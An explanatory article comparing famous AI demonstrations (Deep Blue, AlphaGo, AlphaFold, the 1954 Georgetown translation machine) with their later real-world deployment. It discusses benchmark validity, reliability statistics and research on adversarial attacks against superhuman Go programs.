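# How AI's landmark victories and demonstrations compared with later deployment

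## What a demonstration shows and what deployment requires

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have demonstrated their systems publicly since the 1950s, in matches against human champions, televised quizzes, races and staged tests. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A driverless car from Stanford University won a desert race in 2005, IBM's Watson won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Journalists, investors and many researchers took such victories as signs of what AI would soon do in hospitals, in offices and on ordinary roads. Some of those expectations were met within a few years, some were met a decade late, and some have not been met yet.

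A *demonstration* here is a public showing of an AI system succeeding at a task under conditions that its builders or the organisers chose. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. The word comes from land surveying, where surveyors cut a mark into a surface and measured other heights against it (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*). *Deployment* is regular use by people outside the development team, on cases nobody selected, where errors have real consequences.

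### Three claims from one victory

In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University presented a computer in New York that translated Russian into English. Chemical & Engineering News (1954) reported that it worked with 250 Russian words and six rules, enough for about sixty sentences. According to Asia Times, Léon Dostert, who led the work at Georgetown, had picked sentences with a simple structure, little ambiguity and a restricted vocabulary. Dostert thought that perhaps a hundred rules would cover scientific and technical writing in general. Hutchins (2004) writes in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment* that the experiment was tiny but raised expectations of high-quality automatic translation in the near future.

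Anyone who shared those expectations was making three claims. The first was that this system, or a product built directly from it, would translate documents for people who needed them (*system success*). The second was that its techniques, a dictionary plus hand-written rules, would work in other and larger systems (*method success*). The third was that this would happen by a certain date.

The claims need different evidence. A trial on documents that nobody picked for the purpose is useful evidence that the system works. Whether the method will succeed depends on how the work grows as the task gets harder, and Dostert was extrapolating from six rules to a hundred without having tried anything in between. Predicting a date requires a rate of progress, which can't be measured from a single event.

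One of these claims can also hold while another fails. A company may retire its winning machine while the methods spread, or the methods may stall while a different approach succeeds at the task. Translation roughly followed the second pattern. The broad hope behind the 1954 demonstration came true decades late and largely by other means. The services that most people use today learn from large collections of text instead of following hand-written rules.

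### Construct and predictive validity

Psychologists have long worried about when a test result supports a claim, a problem they call validity. *Construct validity* is how well a test measures the ability its users say it measures. *Predictive validity* is how well a score forecasts a later outcome that matters.

The driving test is an example of both. The ability is safe driving, and the test is a short drive beside an examiner, who scores things like parking and lane control. The later outcome is whether the new driver crashes.

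In the United States, the driving test is a poor predictor of crashes. The National Academies' *Predicting High-Risk Drivers* (2025) reports that 97% of teenagers pass within two attempts, yet nearly a third of newly licensed drivers crash within their first year. A test that almost everybody passes can hardly separate careful drivers from reckless ones, whatever it measures. In a trial with 1,512 teenage learners in Washington State, the same researchers found that hazard perception, the skill of spotting danger early, was more informative. Each 10% gain on questions about rear-end collisions was associated with a 20% lower likelihood of being in the high-risk group. This is a little surprising, since answering questions about hazards resembles everyday driving much less than a road test does. Resemblance to the real task helps, but it does not guarantee that a test will predict well.

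It is hard to check whether a driving test predicts crashes. The Dutch road-safety institute SWOV points out that people who fail are not allowed to drive alone, so nobody can compare their crashes with those of people who passed. British examiners record every minor error, which let researchers partly get around this problem by comparing drivers who passed with a few minor errors against drivers who passed with none. The two groups crashed equally often in their first six months.

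With AI systems, the ability under test is often vaguer than safe driving. The further a claim about that ability goes beyond the test, the weaker the evidence a score provides. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A high score on those problems is decent evidence that the system can also answer linear-algebra questions from a textbook, but weak evidence that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert, because expert reasoning includes a good deal that contest problems don't test.

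Benchmark builders give this far too little attention, judging by *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. A search of titles and abstracts for benchmarks of language models, the kind of AI that produces text, narrowed these to 2,189. A language model screened out the clearly irrelevant papers, 29 expert reviewers went through the remaining 522, and 445 benchmarks qualified.

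About a fifth of the 445 papers did not define what they were measuring. About half of the definitions given were of contested ideas, such as "harmlessness". Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results, so in most of them a reader cannot tell whether the top model won by luck. About 12% of the benchmarks took all their tasks from readily available datasets, and another 27% took some of them that way, while only 17% used any random sampling. Fewer than one in ten set complete real-world tasks.

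Bean and colleagues use AIME, an American mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, to illustrate the problem with convenient samples. Its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score is therefore weak evidence of how well it will handle the larger, more awkward numbers that are common in real problems.

The percentages are somewhat uncertain, because two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately and the review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Still, 16% is low enough that the true figure would probably be low even if the reviewers had miscoded many papers.

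In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested construct validity by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checking whether benchmarks with the same label ranked the models alike. For safety labels, the agreement was often weak. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, were closer to rankings from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. A higher BBQ accuracy may therefore partly reflect a more capable model. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model.

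### What a clean record and a long task imply

Even a valid test usually reports an average, but users need more than a good average. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) drew further requirements from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A system should behave the same way when it repeats a task, cope with small changes in wording or a faulty tool, give warning when it is likely to be wrong, and do only limited damage when it fails. The researchers measured these properties in 15 models working as agents, which carry out tasks through software tools. Accuracy had risen clearly over two years of model releases, but reliability had risen much less.

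Two pieces of arithmetic explain much of the distance between an impressive showing and dependable use.

A system that has run n times without failing may still have a true failure rate above zero. If the rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The conventional 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), an instance of the general formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*. For n above about 30, this is very close to 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this shortcut to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths.

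| Runs without a failure | Failure rate still possible (95% upper bound) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 60 | about 5% |
| 100 | about 3% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

A hundred runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 3%, which would mean thirty failures a day in a service handling a thousand cases daily. A single win is consistent with almost any failure rate. In aviation, US regulators aim for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and confirming that by observation alone would take about three billion hours without one.

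The rule also assumes that the test runs and the later cases come from the same pool. Dostert's sixty sentences were not drawn from Russian scientific writing. Even if the computer had translated all of them perfectly, the 5% in the table would not have applied to the next journal article, and testing more sentences of the same kind would not have changed that. Statisticians use the term *distribution shift* for a difference between the cases a system was built or tested on and the cases it meets in use.

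Errors also compound over long tasks. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and nobody corrects mistakes, all t steps succeed with probability p^t. At 99% reliability per step, a system completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. Raising that to 99% would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 steps. By the 3/n rule, confirming that rate would take about 30,000 steps without an error.

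*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) emphasises a more hopeful implication of the same formula. At 99% accuracy per step, a system has an even chance of completing 69 steps; at 99.9%, 693. An improvement that barely shows on a test of single steps can therefore make a system useful for jobs ten times as long. Dismissing a technology over a few slips in a demonstration can be as wrong as being carried away by a flawless one.

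Real systems break the formula's assumptions in both directions. Sinha and colleagues had language models repeatedly look up a word's number in a list and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but when they had to answer without writing out intermediate reasoning, even the best openly available model tested in this part of the study fell below a 50% chance of an error-free run within 15 rounds. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the earlier rounds, the models made more mistakes later on. Models that reason in writing before they answer did not have this weakness, and the strongest in the study, a version of GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go.

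On realistic work, an agent may notice and repair its own mistakes, which raises its chance of finishing the task. The best-known data on how success varies with task length come from METR, a research organisation that records how long a task takes a human and then checks whether an AI agent can do it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted METR's results fairly well. On that model, the tasks an agent completes 99% of the time are about a seventieth as long as those it completes half the time, and each further "nine" of reliability (99.9%, 99.99%) divides the length by about ten.

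The measured drop looks somewhat steeper than Ord's model implies, at least over the range that METR could observe. Under the model, raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% should shorten the feasible task about threefold, but METR found a four- to sixfold reduction in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. He noted that two curves that fit the data about equally well give estimates that differ twentyfold for the length of task agents can finish 99% of the time. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, then showed that the data do not establish a declining rate either, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. Researchers would need repeated runs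 of the same task to begin to tell the explanations apart. METR can best measure the task length at which agents succeed half the time, but many jobs need 99% success, and nobody yet has a trustworthy way to estimate the task length for 99% from the one for 50%.

### How fame selects the cases

The following sections cover famous victories and widely discussed test results with a documented aftermath. Each case is informative, but the set is a poor basis for statistics because it mostly leaves out systems that failed in public or won something now forgotten, as well as useful systems that went into service without publicity. Fame probably also skews the sample toward victories followed by a triumph or a fiasco, which make better stories than those followed by modest, patchy use.

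The share of these cases that ended well is therefore not an estimate of how often AI demonstrations lead to working products. The driving-test researchers had a similar problem because they had no crash records for people who failed, so they looked for differences among those who passed. The later table of all the cases compares victories in the same way, and it can offer clues about which features of a demonstration were informative about later deployment.

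Whether a system counts as a success also depends on when one looks. An observer in 1959 would have called the forecast for the Georgetown machine wrong, but an observer today can point a phone at a page of Russian and read it in English. A system that has not worked in deployment may still do so, and a working one may later be withdrawn, so any verdict on these cases needs a date.

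## Chess and Go: Deep Blue and AlphaGo

For about fifty years before Deep Blue's victory, computer scientists used chess to measure progress towards machine intelligence. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, hoped in 1949 that work on chess would help researchers attack more important problems. Garry Kasparov said in 1989 that a computer that could beat the world champion could also write the best plays and know everything about history and literature, which he considered impossible. Eight years later he lost to Deep Blue, which could only play chess, as Hoekenga (2007) recounts in *Mind over Machine*.

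### How Deep Blue chose its moves

A chess program looks ahead by building a tree of its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies and so on. The tree grows too quickly for any computer to follow every branch to the end of the game. Shannon's solution, published in 1950, was to stop after a certain number of moves and score each resulting position. The program then works backwards from those scores. It assumes the opponent will choose the reply with the lowest score, and on its own turns it takes the move with the highest. Programmers later added a shortcut. Once the program finds a reply that makes a move worse than one it has already examined, it can skip the other replies to that move.

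Deep Blue ran this procedure on 30 general-purpose processors from IBM's RS/6000 SP line and 480 chips designed only for chess. Software on the processors handled part of the search and passed the rest to the chips. Murray Campbell, one of the machine's builders, said in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* that it searched 100 to 200 million positions a second. It usually looked six to eight moves ahead for each side, and 20 or more in some situations.

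Deep Blue's speed was useful only if it also scored positions well. Its scoring function weighed up to 8,000 features of a position. The team programmed most of them by hand, and machine learning contributed very little to the system. A rook earned extra points for standing on an open column, fewer if an enemy pawn blocked the column, and fewer still if another piece protected that pawn. Grandmasters, chiefly Joel Benjamin, played practice games against the computer to find weaknesses, which the engineers then tried to fix. The grandmasters also supplied a library of 4,000 opening positions, emphasizing openings likely to come up against Kasparov.

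Kasparov won the first match 4–2 in 1996. IBM roughly doubled the computer's speed, added chess knowledge, and won the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997.

Deep Blue won narrowly. Kasparov resigned the second game in a position that chess fans showed the next day to be a draw, and lost the last one after playing an opening move out of order. Campbell had expected the match to end in a tie. Don Dailey, who had worked on a rival program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told Hoekenga that a match that short could have gone either way. The six games were weak evidence that Deep Blue was the stronger player. Programs had been gaining on the best humans for decades, and most specialists expected a computer to win eventually, which was much better evidence that computers would soon overtake people.

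IBM turned down Kasparov's request for another match. According to Campbell, the company had shown what it set out to show and wanted to move on to other research. Deep Blue itself never entered regular use and went to the Smithsonian museum in Washington.

### What carried over from Deep Blue

IBM presented the match as a preview of more useful work. In July 1997, Down To Earth's *Deeper Blue's next move* reported that the technology would cut the average time to develop a drug from 12 years to about six. Drug development still commonly takes a decade or more. *Deep Blue*, an article in IBM's own history series, says the machine's architecture was widely used in financial modelling and was also used in data mining and drug research.

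Whether those claims hold depends on which part of the machine they refer to. Hsu, who designed the chess chips, reports in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that they provided most of the computing power. Their circuits generated chess moves and scored chess positions, so they were no use for tasks such as pricing a portfolio. The RS/6000 SP had wider uses, but IBM hadn't developed it for chess. Within a year of the match, Bartholomew, Greengard and colleagues reported in *IndustryWeek* that similar computers were running at more than 2,800 sites, on hundreds of scientific and commercial tasks. Those uses are very unlikely to have depended on the victory over Kasparov.

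IBM's later Blue Gene supercomputers are sometimes described as Deep Blue's descendants, but IBM's *Blue Gene/L Supercomputer Overview* (2004) begins their history with computers that Columbia University had built for particle physics. That short slide history may leave things out, and some experience from the chess project surely carried over, since Hsu, Campbell and their colleague Joe Hoane all went on to financial modelling and data mining at IBM. But other industries mainly adopted parallel computing, which divides a calculation among many processors and suits problems that split into fairly independent pieces. David Stork, a pattern-recognition researcher whom Hoekenga interviewed, gave the example of simulating airflow around a plane, where some processors can work on the left wing while others work on the nose. Parallel computing did little for computer vision, which Stork considered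 a far harder problem than chess.

The clearest case of a chess project producing a tool for other fields is Cilk, a programming language for parallel computers. Charles Leiserson's group at MIT, a rival to the Deep Blue team, used chess to test Cilk because a chess search branches so irregularly. Researchers later used the language for linear algebra and biological modelling. Leiserson's chess group disbanded because sponsors lost interest once Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov.

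Within chess, the methods succeeded completely. Cheap programs for home computers became strong enough to train grandmasters, and by 2007 Dailey conceded that computers were far stronger than human players. In 1997 Kasparov had suspected that a human was secretly helping the computer, but at the 2006 world championship Veselin Topalov accused Vladimir Kramnik of secretly getting help from a computer.

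### How AlphaGo worked

Go remained difficult for this approach much longer than chess did. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The game has about 10^170 possible positions, and programmers could not write a fixed value for each stone into a scoring function because a stone's value depends on the stones around it.

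In 2007, when amateurs could still easily beat Go programs, Hoekenga described two promising ideas. A Microsoft group had trained a program on 181,000 expert games, and it correctly predicted the expert's next move 34% of the time. Another program, Crazy Stone, evaluated a move by playing thousands of random continuations to the end and counting the results. AlphaGo combined much stronger versions of both methods.

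AlphaGo's first component was a *policy network*, a neural network that assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. DeepMind trained it to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it by having it play against itself and reinforcing the choices that led to wins. The second component, a *value network*, learned from self-play games to estimate the chance of winning from a given position. It evaluated positions, as Deep Blue's 8,000 hand-programmed features had done.

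A tree search then used both networks to pick a move. Starting from the current position, the search repeatedly walks down the tree, and at each point it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, of the lines that begin with the move. P is the probability the policy network assigns to the move, N is the number of times the search has visited the position, n is the number of times it has tried the move, and c is a constant that controls how much it explores less-tried moves.

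Suppose c is 1 and the search has visited a position 100 times. Move A has an average result of 0.55, a probability of 0.40 and 60 tries, so its total is about 0.62. Move B has an average of 0.50 and a probability of 0.10, but the search has tried it only five times, so its total is about 0.67. The search therefore tries B next. If B's average stays at 0.50, A is ahead again after three more tries. This way, the program spends most of its time on good moves without ignoring the others.

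When the walk reaches a new position, AlphaGo scores it by combining the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game, then updates the average score of each move along the path. After many thousands of walks, it plays the move it has tried most often.

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to professional commentators but later proved decisive. Lee won the fourth game after he found an unexpected 78th move and AlphaGo responded with a series of poor moves.

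DeepMind's later programs needed less and less help from people. AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned without human games, starting from random play. It combined the two networks into one and trained it on the results of its own search, adjusting the move probabilities towards the moves the search rated highest and the value estimate towards the game's actual result. As the network improved, the search became stronger and produced better training data. AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. Given only the rules, it learned chess within hours and beat Stockfish, one of the best specialised chess programs. MuZero also learned its own model of what each move would lead to, so its search no longer needed the rules, and it could play both board games and Atari video games.

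### Why games suited these methods

Campbell told Scientific American that computers do well at chess because the rules, the moves and the goal are all well defined, and both players can see the whole board. For programs like AlphaZero, four advantages mattered most:

- **Known rules.** The program can work out exactly what any move will do.
- **Perfect simulation.** A practice game inside the computer is the same as a real one, whereas a simulated patient or street is only an approximation.
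- **A clear score.** Every game ends in a result that nobody disputes, so the program always learns whether it did well.
- **Unlimited practice.** A lost game costs only computing time, and a program can play millions of them.

MuZero relaxed only the first of these. Its search did not need the rules, but the system still needed a simulator for training and a score to maximise.

The four advantages also greatly reduce distribution shift, because a championship match uses the same board and rules as training, and only the opponent can introduce something new.

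### AlphaGo's legacy outside games

On the tenth anniversary of the match, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo's victory showed the technology was ready to speed up science. He also wrote that the company's work on proteins, mathematics, algorithms and general AI models now draws on AlphaGo's approach. The evidence is much stronger for some of these areas than for others.

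It is strongest where the new task shares the advantages of a game. AlphaProof, which Hassabis calls the most direct descendant, combines a language model with AlphaZero's search and learning methods to write formal mathematical proofs. AlphaProof and another system, AlphaGeometry 2, together reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A computer can check a formal proof, which gives the system a clear score in training and lets outsiders verify its answers without trusting DeepMind.

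Video compression has similar advantages, since software can compress the same clip repeatedly and measure the file size and picture quality. DeepMind adapted MuZero to decide how much data to spend on each frame, and in 2022 it reported an average saving of about 4% on a varied set of YouTube videos. That same year AlphaTensor, built on AlphaZero, treated the search for faster matrix multiplication as a game. For four-by-four matrices in arithmetic with only 0 and 1, it found a method that needs 47 multiplications, two fewer than the best previously known, and anyone can verify the result with algebra. AlphaDev, also based on AlphaZero, found shorter sorting routines, which the maintainers of a widely used C++ software library accepted. DeepMind reported speed-ups of up to 70% for very short lists and about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000 items.

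These gains are real but mostly modest in percentage terms, though even a few per cent is useful on a service the size of YouTube. The video figure comes only from DeepMind, but anyone can inspect the mathematics and the sorting code.

Other systems have a looser link to AlphaGo. AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure system, learned mainly from structures that biologists had already worked out, without self-play or a tree search. Hassabis compares AlphaEvolve to AlphaGo because it searches through possible programs. It has language models write and revise code, and keeps the versions that score best. Like AlphaGo, it uses automatic scoring and a great many attempts, but it has no network trained on self-play. Hassabis also says that the latest Gemini models, Google's general-purpose AI, use some techniques pioneered with AlphaGo and AlphaZero. That is plausible, but the article doesn't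 separate their contribution from the rest of Gemini's, and DeepMind's staff, money and reputation after 2016 may have mattered as much as the algorithms. The enthusiasm of 2016 has held up well as a forecast about methods, above all for problems where a computer can try an answer and score it with little computation.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

AlphaGo's successors also reached ordinary users, at least in Go. KataGo, a free program released in 2019 and trained much like AlphaZero, became a practice partner and analysis tool for amateurs and professionals. KataGo is far stronger than any human, but in 2022 researchers showed that a player who would lose to an amateur could beat it almost every time.

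In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent, or *adversary*, solely to defeat KataGo. The adversary played against frozen versions of KataGo, starting with early, weak ones and moving to stronger ones as it improved. It learned only from its own moves, and its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could see the network's output for any position but had no access to its weights.

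The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo played with little or no search. A simple ban on premature passing stopped the attack completely. The researchers then trained a second adversary against the patched program.

This attack exploited a more serious weakness. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Human players can easily see this threat.

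More search helped KataGo only to a limited extent. The researchers measured search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans, the adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against the unpatched program. At ten million visits, which would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

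Other superhuman programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without retraining, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, though a player this weak should have won none. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy by studying its games. Playing without computer help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other players repeated the attack on several programs. Wang and colleagues also cite Timbers and colleagues, who trained an opponent that won 65% of its games against a copy of AlphaZero using 800 visits.

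Matches against champions could not have revealed this flaw. Champions try to win by playing good Go, so their games test how well a program handles good Go but provide little evidence of its *worst-case strength*, meaning its performance against the opponent best suited to beating it. More games of the same kind would not have helped much either. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited the flaw.

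### How far the defences helped

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions that contained the dangerous rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training, by 2023, it won 47% of games against the updated KataGo at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, tested that defence in later versions of KataGo and added two of their own. The first was nine rounds of training in which an adversary learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat that adversary. The second replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Wu had suggested that the older design might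 cause the weakness, because it could learn a local rule for judging whether stones are safe, and such a rule would fail on large rings. The team's summary of the work, *Beyond the Board*, gives the results for the December 2023 version.

| Defence | KataGo-style program's visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Added ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same version | 65,536 | 27% |
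| Added ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rates in the table are minimum estimates of each program's vulnerability, since a better adversary might win more often. The 27% and 56% rates come from different adversaries, so the rise does not mean that KataGo got worse between December and May. Against the nine-round defence, one adversary, trained separately with less than 5% of the computing power spent on the program, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. A different adversary won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, so testing only the first might have wrongly suggested that a bit more search solved the problem.

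Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring trick, with differences that a human would hardly notice. In another, entirely new attack, KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason and then could not recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. The adversary that used this attack beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91% of games at 512 visits, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

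The vision transformer's losses were strong evidence against Wu's explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause instead. Self-play provided the unlimited practice that made AlphaZero possible, but a program that practises only against copies of itself may never reach the positions that expose a mistake they all share, even over many millions of games.

These attacks matter little to most people who use KataGo to review their games, since they aren't trying to trap it. Similar weaknesses would matter a great deal in a system that criminals or an enemy had a reason to attack. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so the attacks' win rates can't be assumed to apply to other kinds of AI. The defences did increase the computing power needed for an attack, and blocking any one known attack took fairly little. In the nine-round experiment,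 finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the program to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think that faster ways of finding attacks might eventually make a robust Go program possible.

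## Protein structure: AlphaFold's win in a blind contest

In 2020, four years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, DeepMind won a contest to predict the shapes of proteins, a task that biologists already needed done. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what it does. Reading the order of the amino acids from a gene is cheap, but measuring the shape in a laboratory can take months or years, so researchers had tried for half a century to compute the shape from the sequence. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did this with accuracy comparable to laboratory experiments for about two-thirds of the contest's proteins.

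### How CASP works

The contest, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), has run every two years since 1994. Laboratories supply proteins whose structures they have measured but not published, or are about to measure. Entrants receive the amino-acid sequences and usually have three weeks to return predicted structures, while automatic servers have 72 hours. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measurements, as Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues explain in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (2021). Entrants can't look up the answers or choose the proteins, whereas Dostert picked the sentences for the 1954 translation machine.

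CASP's main score is GDT_TS, short for "global distance test, total score". Assessors lay the prediction over the measured structure and compare the position of one central carbon atom in each amino acid. They calculate the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1 ångström (Å) of their measured positions, then within 2, 4 and 8 Å, and average the four percentages. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, slightly less than the width of a carbon atom. If the percentages are 60, 80, 96 and 100, the score is 84.

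A score above 50 usually means the overall fold is right. Above 90, the remaining differences are about as large as the expected experimental error, according to CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020).

*Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median score of 92.4 for AlphaFold 2. The assessors scored 92 domains, which are compact sections of proteins, and AlphaFold 2 scored above 90 on 58 of them. CASP ranks entrants by adding up how many standard deviations each of their scores lies above the average. AlphaFold 2 totalled 244.0 and the runner-up, from David Baker's group at the University of Washington, totalled 90.8, according to CASP's *TS Analysis*. Per domain, AlphaFold 2 averaged 2.7 standard deviations above the field, and Baker's group averaged 1.0.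 *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that AlphaFold 2's median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method.

This was much stronger evidence than Deep Blue's six games. It also fitted a trend. The best scores on the hardest proteins had risen to just above 60 in 2018, when an earlier AlphaFold won, and reached about 85 in 2020. *High-accuracy protein structure prediction in CASP14* (Pereira, Simpkin and colleagues, 2021) found that by 2020 Baker's group had also overtaken the 2018 AlphaFold, at least in placing the backbone.

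### Why the result carried over

CASP tested the same task that biologists use AlphaFold for, which is predicting a protein's structure from its sequence. The contest proteins came from laboratories' current work, so they resembled the proteins users would care about. They were probably harder than average, since the organisers choose targets to challenge entrants, as the review *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* points out.

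DeepMind also tested AlphaFold 2 on thousands of structures published after its training data ended. For 3,144 protein chains without a close relative in the training data, Jumper and colleagues found a median backbone error of 1.46 Å. That error is larger than the contest figure, but it covers whole chains, where a small mistake in how two domains fit together can misplace many atoms.

DeepMind's researchers checked each prediction in the contest entry and intervened in a few cases. One protein had 2,180 amino acids, but the network had trained on stretches of only 256, and parts of the prediction came out unfolded. The team predicted some sections separately and gave those predictions to the network as a guide. It then trained the network on stretches of 384, after which the automatic version averaged 86.5 on that protein's sections, slightly better than the hand-assisted entry's 85.4.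 Without this additional training, the contest result would have overstated what users could get without expert help.

CASP also leaves out proteins whose structures laboratories can't measure. This matters because many human proteins contain stretches with no fixed shape. AlphaFold gives every amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, and only 36% of the amino acids in human proteins score above 90.

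Success in CASP did not always carry over to other work. The contest also tests programs that judge which of several predictions is most accurate, and in 2020 the best of them typically chose one within about 10 points of the best available. That year the CASP community also predicted the shapes of ten coronavirus proteins, and laboratories later measured two of them. AlphaFold's predictions were by far the most accurate, but only one judging program ranked an AlphaFold prediction first, and only for one protein. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suspect that AlphaFold's predictions were so much better than the rest that programs that relied on consensus rejected them. This is a case of distribution shift, since the judging programs had worked tolerably on ordinary predictions but failed on unusually good ones.

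### From victory to public database

CASP announced the result on 30 November 2020. Less than eight months later, on 22 July 2021, DeepMind and EMBL-EBI, the European Bioinformatics Institute, opened a free database of predictions that included nearly all human proteins. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reported that laboratory measurements then covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins.

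The AlphaFold database has since grown to more than 241 million structures, according to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes*. By March 2026 it had over 3.4 million users in 190 countries, according to EMBL's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database*. Rivals also adopted the program, and the most successful entries at the 2022 contest incorporated it, according to Nature's *After AlphaFold*. AlphaFold 2 was therefore a system success within a year and a method success soon afterwards.

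### How accurate the predictions are

The most informative independent check is *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023). Earlier tests had mostly compared predictions with published structures, which are themselves interpretations of experimental data. For 102 proteins, the researchers compared predictions with maps made from the experimental data, which show where the electrons are in a protein crystal. The average correlation with the maps was 0.56 for the predictions and 0.86 for the published structures. The researchers used AlphaFold predictions, but not the published structures, to help build the maps, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold.

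Some disagreement is normal, because a protein's shape shifts slightly with its surroundings. The researchers therefore also compared pairs of measured structures of the same protein in different crystals.

| Difference | AlphaFold against measured structure | Same protein in two crystal forms |
|---|---|---|
| Median backbone difference | 1.0 Å | 0.6 Å |
| Backbone atoms more than 2 Å apart | about 10%, where confidence was above 90 | 5% |
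| Side chains in a substantially different position | 20% | 6% |
| Side chains clearly incompatible with the data | 7% | 2% |

Side chains branch off a protein's backbone and often do its chemical work. AlphaFold's side chains were clearly wrong for 7% of the 733 amino acids that the original publications had singled out for discussion, the same rate as elsewhere.

How much this matters depends on the use. An error of 1 Å hardly affects a comparison between distantly related proteins, but it can spoil a calculation of how a drug fits into a pocket. The confidence score helps users judge the risk, since 77% of backbone atoms with confidence below 70 were off by more than 2 Å. But some high-confidence atoms are also badly misplaced, so treating them all as measurements will sometimes lead to large errors.

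### Flexible regions, bound molecules and mutations

Many proteins change shape as they work. One contest protein, a transporter in a cell membrane, opens alternately to the inside and outside of the cell. AlphaFold 2's first five predictions for it were nearly identical, and DeepMind's researchers had to alter the inputs by hand to get the other shape. Another contest protein moved so much in solution that a single predicted structure could match only part of its behaviour.

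AlphaFold 2 also does not model drugs, metal ions and other molecules that bind to a protein. It can sometimes predict a binding site's shape correctly anyway, as it did for a contest protein that holds a zinc ion, because the protein's sequence contains enough information. It is much less accurate when contact with a different protein determines the shape. DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 later added small molecules, DNA and RNA, and the public database began to include protein complexes in March 2026.

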